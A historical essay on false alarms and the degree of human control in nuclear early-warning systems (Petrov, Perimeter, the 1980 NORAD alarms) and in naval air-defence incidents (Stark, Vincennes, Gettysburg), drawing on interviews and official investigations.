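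That small chance makes automatic firing much harder to justify than it is on a ship under missile attack. In 1979 and 1980 American officers held more than 3,000 conferences about signals from their missile-warning sensors, and judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening to North America. The figures come from a Senate report that Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, uses in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). None of the signals came from an attack. A machine that took over the threatening cases, judged 99 in every 100 correctly and fired on the rest could have started a nuclear war about once a year.

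The fear of being unable to retaliate was also reasonable. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers, most of which John Hines conducted for the Pentagon in the early 1990s. One of the designers, A. S. Kalashnikov, had helped test how well missile silos survived explosions. In another version of the interview record, OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, he estimated that the Soviet Union could have launched about 2 per cent of its missiles after an all-out American strike. Two Soviet research institutes had put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. Kalashnikov mainly blamed communications, since only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

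### How the satellites raised an alarm

Soviet radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which left at most about 15 minutes before it landed. In December 1982 the military accepted a second source of warning, the Oko satellites. These monitored the American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust and could report a launch about 30 minutes before impact.

A computer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, processed the satellite data and judged whether a signal came from a launch. The system graded the threat as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the computer appears to have sent at least some alarms up the chain of command automatically. The designers were particularly proud that a computer made this assessment instead of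 a person.

The duty crew could view the satellite picture, check the equipment and report their own opinion. They could contradict an alarm but apparently could not withhold it. The Soviet Union had therefore automated identification but left every later decision to people.

### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the shift at Serpukhov-15 when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability grade. The United States and the Soviet Union were on very bad terms, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

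The reported missiles were probably reflected sunlight. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, one of the satellites was almost 32,000 km up and in line with both the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana. High clouds over the field could each have reflected bright sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. They call this a guess, but it fits what happened afterwards. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and the next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

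Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he gave several reasons:

- An attack without warning seemed unlikely to him, even in a tense year.
- He expected the United States to begin a war with a massive strike, and not with five missiles from one base.
- The warning system was new, and he knew that it was unreliable.
- No radar had confirmed the launches.
- The reliability grade was too good, since he did not think the system could reach its highest grade in those conditions.

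The London policy institute Chatham House adds that Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and that he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He distrusted the machine because he knew it well, and his distrust was not algorithm aversion, since the machine was wrong.

Petrov also said later that he had put the odds at 50/50. At even odds, the evidence could not settle what he should report, so he presumably also considered which mistake would be worse. The accounts of that night do not fully agree. Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action, whereas Podvig's later account and Chatham House say he reported a false alarm. Chatham House says bad weather prevented a visual check. Podvig says the crew made the check and it did not confirm the launches, which would have been much better evidence of a false alarm.

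### The command centres above Petrov

In the popular version of this story, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig, who accepts Petrov's account of his own actions, thinks this misunderstands the system he worked in. At least three levels of command stood above the satellite centre, and none of them could launch anything merely because its computer had counted five missiles. Podvig describes the procedure as follows:

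1. The satellite centre's alarm went to the headquarters of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, then to the General Staff. Officers at each level could assess it.
2. If the General Staff accepted the alarm, its duty officer set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime the command system was physically unable to carry a launch order, and this command made it able to do so. It did not launch anything.
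4. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

In the late 1960s the Soviet government considered launching on warning, but chose instead to absorb a strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but Podvig says the decision to launch would still have depended on detecting the first explosions.

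General-Colonel Varfolomei Korobushin remembered it differently. He had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, and was responsible for their control systems. He told Hines and colleagues that the main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, and that he believed they had achieved it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book Podvig edited in 2001, also treats launch on warning as a main option in Soviet doctrine, though Podvig has since changed his view.

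A general who built a capability may well assume that the leaders meant to use it. Podvig accepts that the equipment allowed a launch on warning. Korobushin also said that the military did not consider a satellite alarm confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. The disagreement therefore has limited bearing on the Petrov story, because in September 1983 there were no missiles for the radars to track.

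According to Korobushin's figures, an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed about 60 seconds to get ready. That left nearly 13 minutes for a decision after radar confirmation. By comparison, a ship's crew might have 17 seconds against a supersonic missile. Thirteen minutes is very little time to decide on nuclear war, but it is enough for a telephone call, so speed alone did not require the Soviet leaders to hand the decision to a machine.

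Other incidents support the view that officers did not automatically trust the warning system. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East, wanting to impress a visiting party official, ran his computer in training mode without telling anyone. Higher command centres, including the General Staff's, received an alarm about missiles from China. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to hit. In March 1979 a radar's computer processed the trajectory of an American calibration missile as if it were a real attack. Podvig says that neither alarm set off the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one of them obeyed.

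Petrov correctly reported a false alarm even though the computer's own reliability grade showed no sign of a problem, and his report helped the officers above him. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack, but they would probably have found the mistake themselves. The worst likely result was a preliminary command, which would have removed an important safeguard at a bad time but would not have started a war. This assumes that leaders would have followed a procedure that no real attack ever tested.

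### Perimeter, condition by condition

Waiting for explosions before retaliating protected the Soviet Union against false alarms, but it also raised the risk of failing to retaliate against a real attack, since the first explosion might kill everyone entitled to order a response. General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, recalled that the military first worked on making an unauthorised launch impossible, then turned to what he called "the opposite question", how to guarantee a launch. Its answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand.

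Perimeter used command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. The *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* chapter gives three conditions for retaliation without a direct order from the country's leader:

1. **Authority given in advance.** The leader had to authorise a central or reserve command centre to retaliate, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
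2. **Nuclear explosions.** Sensors had to detect them on Soviet territory, from seismic shocks and other effects.
3. **Loss of contact.** Equipment had to confirm that the command centre could no longer communicate with the leader.

If all three held, the command centre could launch using its own codes. The command rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order. Missiles in silos could then fire without action by their local crews.

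Nobody involved seems to dispute that this last part was automatic. The order could get through even if cables were cut and crews were dead, and no lieutenant in a bunker could refuse to obey it. The design fits two of the explanations set out earlier, loss of communications and distrust of subordinates, but we cannot tell from it which mattered more.

The argument is about what happened between the third condition and the launch of the command rockets. In the original plan, the leader could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the system would launch the rockets by itself if it received no order to stop within a set period.

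The automatic retaliation planned for "Dead Hand" might have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusted the machine to retaliate after his death could wait to see whether an alarm was real. But if communications failed while the leader was alive, he could not send the order to stop, and the same failure would count as evidence that he was dead. According to the chapter, the officials who decided to deploy Perimeter took account of the danger that nobody would be able to stop it, and by all indications it never went into service in this form.

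Soviet documents that Podvig cites also support this. In the 1980s officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a period of threat and telling the adversary about it. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated in that mode. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though he does not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post would have had.

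### What the witnesses said about the trigger

The most direct account of a refusal comes from Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer whom Hines interviewed in September 1993. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, which had sensors for light, radiation and seismic shock and would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented the design to Iurii Mozzhorin, the director of his institute, and Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry, and both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and Surikov said that nobody ever built it. Hines and colleagues infer in their record of the interview that Akhromeyev was by then Chief of the General Staff, a post he took up in September 1984.

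Korobushin had given Hines a very different account nine months earlier. The others who described the system fall between them.

| Witness | His position | What he said about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists and needs nobody to push a button, but it is switched off except in a crisis |
| Kataev, June 1993 | Senior adviser on defence industry to the party's Central Committee | A leader can unblock it, after which local sensors launch the rockets |
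| Danilevich, December 1992 | Adviser on doctrine to the chiefs of the General Staff | The military built the command rockets but rejected automatic launch as too dangerous |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Designer of the trigger | Akhromeyev rejected it and nobody built it |
| Yarynich, in later accounts | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | The system as a whole was partly automatic |

Korobushin's testimony is the most puzzling. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeyev to reject the trigger but later told an American that it was in service. He may have been describing the command rockets loosely, or he may have had a motive to exaggerate, since a deterrent works better if the other side believes in it. He brought up the Dead Hand when asked about an American plan for limited nuclear strikes, and said it would have made the plan futile. In the same month, Danilevich admitted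 that Soviet threats to answer a single nuclear weapon with full force had been propaganda.

Kataev's account resembles Korobushin's but does not independently support it, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Six months later, Kataev spoke at the institute Surikov headed and still described the trigger as part of the system. He was specific about how it worked, so he may have known the design without knowing that Akhromeyev had rejected it.

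Danilevich appeared to contradict himself. He first told Hines and colleagues that after seismic activity revealed a massive hit, a rocket would give the signal "for the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". When Hines asked about automatic systems directly, he replied that the idea was very dangerous, could cause an accidental war and had never been developed in practice. The two answers are compatible if he meant that a person would decide to launch the rocket and the missiles would then respond automatically to its signal, but this is unclear from the interview.

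Yurii Kirshin, a retired general, told Hines that Danilevich was better informed than Korobushin about strategy, because the Rocket Forces did not see the General Staff's most sensitive plans. This is a reason to prefer Danilevich's account of what the leaders intended, but less reason to prefer his account of what the Rocket Forces had installed, which was Korobushin's job.

West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Colonel Valery Yarynich had the job of perfecting Perimeter, which it calls "partially automatic", and that the system went on combat duty in 1985. Podvig relies on Yarynich's 2003 book to describe the procedure in which the reserve command post waits for explosions and the loss of the leadership.

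The American analyst Bruce Blair interviewed designers and operators of the system, and US officials confirmed important details. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) says that the General Staff would send part of the launch codes to a radio bunker outside Moscow, which could then act alone. A small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was automatic. In November 1984 American intelligence watched a test in which one missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed an order that launched a second missile 40 minutes later. The test is good evidence that the command rockets worked, but it is not evidence about the trigger, because the General Staff had activated the system for the exercise.

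Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, list Blair among those who believe that Perimeter became operational with an automatic trigger. His 1993 description is less clear-cut, because a team carrying out mechanical procedures would be in the loop but might have had no practical control. The team would be underground, with evidence of nuclear explosions and no contact with Moscow, and it is hard to see what information they could have had beyond what the sensors detected. RAND describes the Dead Hand as allowing a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which would be true with or without such a team.

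The evidence best supports the view that engineers designed a fully automatic trigger and their civilian superiors liked it, but the General Staff refused it. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own work, and his account agrees with the documents, Danilevich's considered answer and the 2001 chapter. The refusal also fits the General Staff's desire for control, since commanders who wanted it might well dislike a launch they could not stop. Akhromeyev told Hines in 1991 that the General Staff had worked for years to have the missile arsenal "in hand", and gestured as if holding a horse's reins.

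### Predelegation and the American false alarms

The United States also had to plan for its leaders being killed, and it relied more on officers. Under predelegation, senior commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair called these arrangements a version of the doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry" and said they existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

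The Americans had command rockets too. Danilevich thought they had built an automatic system first, but agreed when Hines pointed out that someone had to push a button to launch the American rockets. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* confirms that using them required an active human decision. From 1967 an airborne command post also supported the rockets, carrying people who could still give orders after an attack on the ground.

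The Soviet and American systems were more alike than their reputations suggest. Without its automatic trigger, Perimeter also depended on authority that the leader had given in advance to a command post. The Soviet system limited that authority to very few people and used sensors to check that the conditions held, while the American system left more of this judgement to commanders. The Soviet system therefore risked a sensor malfunction, and the American system risked a commander misunderstanding or acting too soon.

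American officers relied on conferences to assess warnings of an attack. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command centres compared what they were seeing. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the President, but none had taken place before 1980.

In November 1979, data from a test scenario got into the live warning computers and appeared on the command centres' screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no launches. The mistake was much like the one at the Soviet radar station the year before.

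The alarms of June 1980 lasted longer. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, which draws on documents that do not always agree, the main one began at 2.25 a.m. on 3 June. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The command had its own data from the sensors that watched for submarine missiles, and the sensors had detected nothing. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to start their engines.

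NORAD, the headquarters that received data from every warning satellite and radar, reported at 2.28 that all was clear. The crews soon shut down their engines, but the false numbers returned and spread to the Pentagon's screen. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference at 2.39, and a minute later NORAD judged the information false. One display showed 220 missiles that had already landed, which should have been easy to doubt. Even so, at 2.49 the duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off. The conference ended at 2.57.

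Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The Pentagon's conference took only about two minutes to dismiss the alarm, but Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and waited another 13 minutes before ending its alert. Engineers traced the problem to a 47-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent the other centres a message containing the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the lines were working. The chip had been inserting the digit 2 into that number at random.

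People stopped these false alarms, and there is no sign that anyone came near to ordering a launch, but Podvig is less impressed by how they did it. According to the Senate report, everyone was convinced the data were wrong, yet they kept escalating through the steps set out for a real attack. The Senate investigators thought the second conference on 3 June was a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, because NORAD had already said several times that there was none. He thinks the officers needed a checklist with an option for not trusting the equipment, and that they did not feel free to create one.

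The conferences worked because NORAD could compare the numbers on the screens with the original sensor data. More people on the call would not have helped if they had all been looking at the same faulty assessment. Podvig extends this point to AI by imagining that the screen had shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment of the situation. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the algorithm had reached that assessment.

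### Promises of human control

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These promises rule out Surikov's trigger but would not have ruled out much else in this history. People made the decisions in June 1980 and September 1983, and on a lenient reading a Perimeter crew carrying out its mechanical procedures would also count as human control. The 2022 paper goes further than the 2024 statement by covering actions critical to informing a decision as well as executing it. The errors of 1980 and 1983 arose at the informing stage, but governments have not explained how much of the processing a computer may do before the information no longer counts as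 under human control.

Russia's written doctrine now gives its warning system a larger role. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain, and that the old reasons for waiting still apply.

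Under a North Korean law quoted in Political Bytes (2026), a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. The word "automatically" could refer to a machine or to officers with standing orders to fire. Either reading would discourage an attack on the country's leader, so North Korea has little reason to clarify the wording.

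Outsiders may be no better able to check such claims than Hines was in Moscow. He and his colleagues admitted that tape recorders made some Soviet witnesses uncomfortable, and that a witness's colleagues sometimes sat in. They wrote up the interviews with Surikov and Korobushin from notes. They argued that the great advantage of interviews is that people can explain why they made a decision, which written records rarely do. But Akhromeyev's reasons for refusing the trigger are known only from other people. He died in 1991, before the witnesses gave the accounts of it discussed here, and the notes of his own interviews do not mention it.

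Even a participant's recollection of the previous day can be wrong. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with the military. Podvig found no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirmed this, and he found some evidence that officials had only demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin after the event.

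Podvig says there are virtually no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents, though he is fairly confident that the most serious accidents are now known. The American record is better but also has gaps. NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Nobody recorded these failures before June 1980.

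## Investigations of ship air defence: Stark, Vincennes and Gettysburg

The US Navy opens a formal investigation when a warship loses sailors or shoots down the wrong aircraft. Investigators can question the crew within days and, on newer ships, check their answers against computer records. They are therefore better able than anyone interviewing retired generals to determine who or what made a decision. In the three cases covered here, the frigate *Stark* did not fire at an attacker, the cruiser *Vincennes* fired at an airliner, and the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at friendly aircraft.

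### The Stark's defences on the night of the attack

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp finished the official inquiry within a month. The version the U.S. Navy (2018) later released has nearly all of Sharp's opinions blacked out but keeps most of the chronology.

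The crew of the *Stark* knew the fighter was there. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), an American radar aircraft had reported it more than an hour before the attack as "unidentified, assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi". The ship's operators tracked it from 9.01 p.m. At 9.03, when the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, one of them asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. The fighter turned towards the ship at 9.05. The officer noticed the turn at 9.07, at about the time the fighter fired its first missile, which hit at 9.09.

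| Equipment | Purpose | State during the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tracker on the air-search radar | Turn echoes into tracks | Out of order | The captain had not reported the fault, and an operator tracked the fighter by hand |
| Phalanx gun | Shoot down missiles close to the ship | Stand-by | Its operator had gone to the toilet at 8.50, and nobody else made it ready |
| Chaff launchers | Release decoys to draw missiles away | Unarmed until 9.08 | A sailor had to go on deck to arm them |
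| Two fire-control radars | Lock on to a target for the weapons | One in stand-by, one only searching | Nobody ordered a lock until the last two minutes |

Phalanx was the only weapon in this list that could have fired by itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported that it could destroy a missile within about a mile of the ship, and that experts thought nothing else aboard could stop one so close. A missile at Mach 0.9 covers a mile in about five seconds, so there is a strong case for letting such a gun fire without human approval.

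The *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. This fear of error, listed among the explanations for refusing automation, was sensible in a gulf full of neutral traffic. But it doesn't explain why the gun was not even in manual, as Sharp found. According to a U.S. Naval Institute reconstruction, the crew put it in stand-by at 9.08, whereas the inquiry found that it had been in stand-by throughout.

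Most of Sharp's other findings concern inattention. The executive officer, the second in command, came in on routine business five minutes before the attack and did not ask what was happening. An ensign who needed the weapons control console had to ask him to get up from it. A lookout's warning of an incoming missile reached the bridge but not the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. That officer and the captain had different beliefs about the level of readiness the captain had set.

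It is also unclear whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. Phalanx had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. They wrongly believed that practice firing was allowed only in approved areas. The ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. For these reasons, and because nobody was at the gun's controls for most of the attack, the *Stark* is weak evidence that keeping a person in the loop caused 37 deaths.

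### New orders in the Gulf

The Navy reprimanded Brindel and the ship's weapons officer, and both were to leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

It also revised the rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that the new rules clarified a commander's authority to act on signs of hostile intent. Commanders did not have to wait to be shot at, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. His account is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the main source on the *Vincennes*.

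The change was partly one of emphasis. The orders in force on the night of the attack already told captains that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The same sentence was still in the orders in 1988, but by then captains also knew what had happened to Brindel.

By May 1988 a standing order also told ships in the Gulf to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Every airliner leaving Iran was therefore an assumed enemy until someone found a reason to change the label. The *Stark* had been told that an Iraqi aircraft was assumed friendly, so the two labels partly reflect American relations with the two countries.

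### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired at the *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and Captain Will Rogers took his ship towards them at high speed. The *Vincennes* opened fire at 6.43 Greenwich time and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. At 6.47, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The Airbus was running 27 minutes late, and its route to Dubai followed an airway that passed over the battle.

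Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes as well as the crew's testimony. The positions below come from the tapes.

| Time | The aircraft's distance and height | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft | An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as the standing instruction required |
| 6.48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor looked for it in the airline schedule |
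| 6.49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The ship began radio warnings |
| 6.50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The supervisor reported a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 fighter, and another sailor put that label on the large screen. One of the ship's guns jammed |
| 6.51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship told its task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles. He told it to warn the aircraft first. An officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him |
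| 6.52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Rogers held his fire |
| 6.53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | The frigate *Sides* sent a last warning. A petty officer on the *Vincennes* began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 6.54 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft | Rogers turned the firing key at five seconds past. Two missiles left 17 seconds later and hit the Airbus at 13,500 ft, 8 miles away |

All 290 people on board died. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

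The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its operators thought it was an Iranian airliner, and one witness remembered people shouting about a commercial aircraft. Their captain judged that it was no threat to his ship, partly because of its course and because it was emitting no radar signals. His decision was easier than Rogers's, as the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gunfight. But the operators' correct suspicion did not reach Rogers.

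### What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

Aegis did not identify Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, despite frequent claims that it did and that the crew ignored it. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognise a type of aircraft, and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft that replied to the IFF query with code 6760 in Mode III. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, and Fogarty called it the least reliable mode for identification. A person could have inferred from this evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but Aegis had not done so.

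The tapes show the aircraft climbing continuously, and testimony from the *Sides* supports this. But on the *Vincennes*, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about air tracks, reported that it was descending. Three others on watch supported him, though perhaps not independently. The medical officers whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what they are seeing distort the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have been calling out distances, which were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes.

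Some witnesses may have misremembered what they saw. Several sailors remembered a height of 7,800 ft. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the wreck, which passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The identification supervisor said he had seen an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes linked no such reply to the Airbus. But the supervisor's equipment accepted replies only from a chosen distance, called the range gate, which did not follow the selected aircraft as it moved. He had left the gate over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The supervisor may therefore have read a real signal correctly and attached it to the wrong aircraft.

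### Did the system work?

Fogarty found that Aegis had functioned as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. On this reading, Aegis provided correct data, which people under stress disregarded.

The altitude evidence supports part of this. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, noted that the officer advising Rogers on air defence had a small display directly in front of him that showed the correct altitude. The officer did not check it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. But "overrode" is misleading, because the computer had made no recommendation about the Airbus for him to reject. He mistakenly trusted a colleague's spoken report without checking it, and neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes that well.

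The other reading is that the design made such a mistake likely. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude. Anyone checking whether an aircraft was climbing had to look down at a small read-out and, apparently, compare the number with an earlier one. Crowe visited a mock-up of the control room and concluded that captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the large screens to indicate whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens, and asked the Navy to find a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft.

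These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the finding that Aegis performed well. If a ship needs a different display to prevent the same mistake, the old display probably helped cause it. Ding's *Machine Failing* argues more generally that software can fail its users even when it meets every technical requirement.

Operators also had trouble with the controls. The tapes show the officer at the anti-air warfare console repeatedly pressing buttons that only brought up a prompt to select a weapon. Another operator pressed a request button more than 20 times while waiting for that officer to complete the authorisation. The delay may have been due to the officer as much as the console, since Crist described him as inexperienced and trained only on the job.

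The case against the design also includes a more speculative argument about track numbers. The *Vincennes* first gave the Airbus the number 4474, while the *Sides* called it 4131. The computers correctly recognised that the two tracks were the same aircraft and kept 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship's data gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who then typed the old number would have received the friendly aircraft's speed and height.

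Fogarty concluded that no "crossover" had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Someone could still have typed 4474, and one operator did call it up for five seconds. The aircraft he saw was flying at 448 knots. Two other operators later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the Airbus, which was flying at about 380. The similarity may be a coincidence. The petty officer who reported the descent knew that the number had changed, and anyone looking up 4474 should have noticed that the aircraft was 110 miles away. But nobody could recover the console actions of Rogers, his air-defence adviser or the officer directing the ship's weapons, so the tapes do not show whether these three, who mattered most, called up 4474.

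Officers also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield without answering. Crowe could be right, since Rogers had many reasons for suspicion. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and a correct report of a steady climb would at least have supported the officer who suggested it was an airliner.

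The evidence therefore suggests that the crew and the equipment both contributed to the shootdown. The crew had the correct height and failed to read it, but the equipment displayed it where busy people were unlikely to look and also supplied a misleading IFF reply. The shootdown is a poor argument for automatic fire, because the result would have depended on the rules someone had entered. One identification rule active that day covered only aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more, so it would not have applied to the Airbus, but a rule copied from the standing instruction on Iranian tracks would have labelled it an assumed enemy, as the operator did.

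### The Gettysburg shoots down its own side

By December 2024 American ships had been under attack in the Red Sea for more than a year. The Houthi movement in Yemen had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser escorting the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, arrived on 18 December. Four days later it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 jets and narrowly missed another. The downed jet's two crew members ejected, and Janes reported that rescuers recovered them, one with minor injuries.

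The jets were returning to the carrier after a Houthi attack. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser's screens showed them as "unknown" and that the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot of the first jet at first thought the cruiser's missile was heading for a Houthi weapon, but it then changed course towards him.

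The identification equipment was unreliable this time. The cruiser's IFF and the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had both been failing for weeks. Task & Purpose adds that a second system for locating friendly forces was also deficient.

The crew might have allowed for this if they had known about it. A new watch had come on duty while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* says they had no clear idea which identification functions were working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before so that a helicopter could land. The operators seem to have treated the lack of a friendly signal as information about the aircraft, when it may have come from a fault. Their error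 resembles omission-type automation bias.

The Navy's investigators nevertheless treated the shots as the captain's decisions. They judged that these "were wrong when measured across the totality of information available" to him, as quoted by Ubiratã Online. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain a good one, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the captain firmly enough.

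The coverage does not indicate that the *Gettysburg* was firing in automatic mode. People made the decision to fire, but they lacked a reliable picture of which aircraft were friendly, and human control could not make up for that. The Navy has since spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, so it evidently did not regard the mistake as purely human.

### Which mistake ends a career

The inequality given earlier leaves out how the Navy treats captains after a mistake. Suppose a captain thinks only about his career and expects the same punishment for failing to fire at an attacker as for firing at a harmless aircraft. He should fire when he believes the chance that a track is hostile is above 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 20 per cent if he expects four times the punishment for failing to fire, and rises to 80 per cent if he expects four times the punishment for firing wrongly.

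Fear of blame also affects how a captain sets his weapons before anything happens. Fear of being blamed for a false shot is a reason to keep a gun in manual, while fear of being blamed for missing an attacker is a reason to put it in automatic. Brindel said he kept Phalanx in manual, which guarded against a false shot, but he lost his career over a missed attacker.

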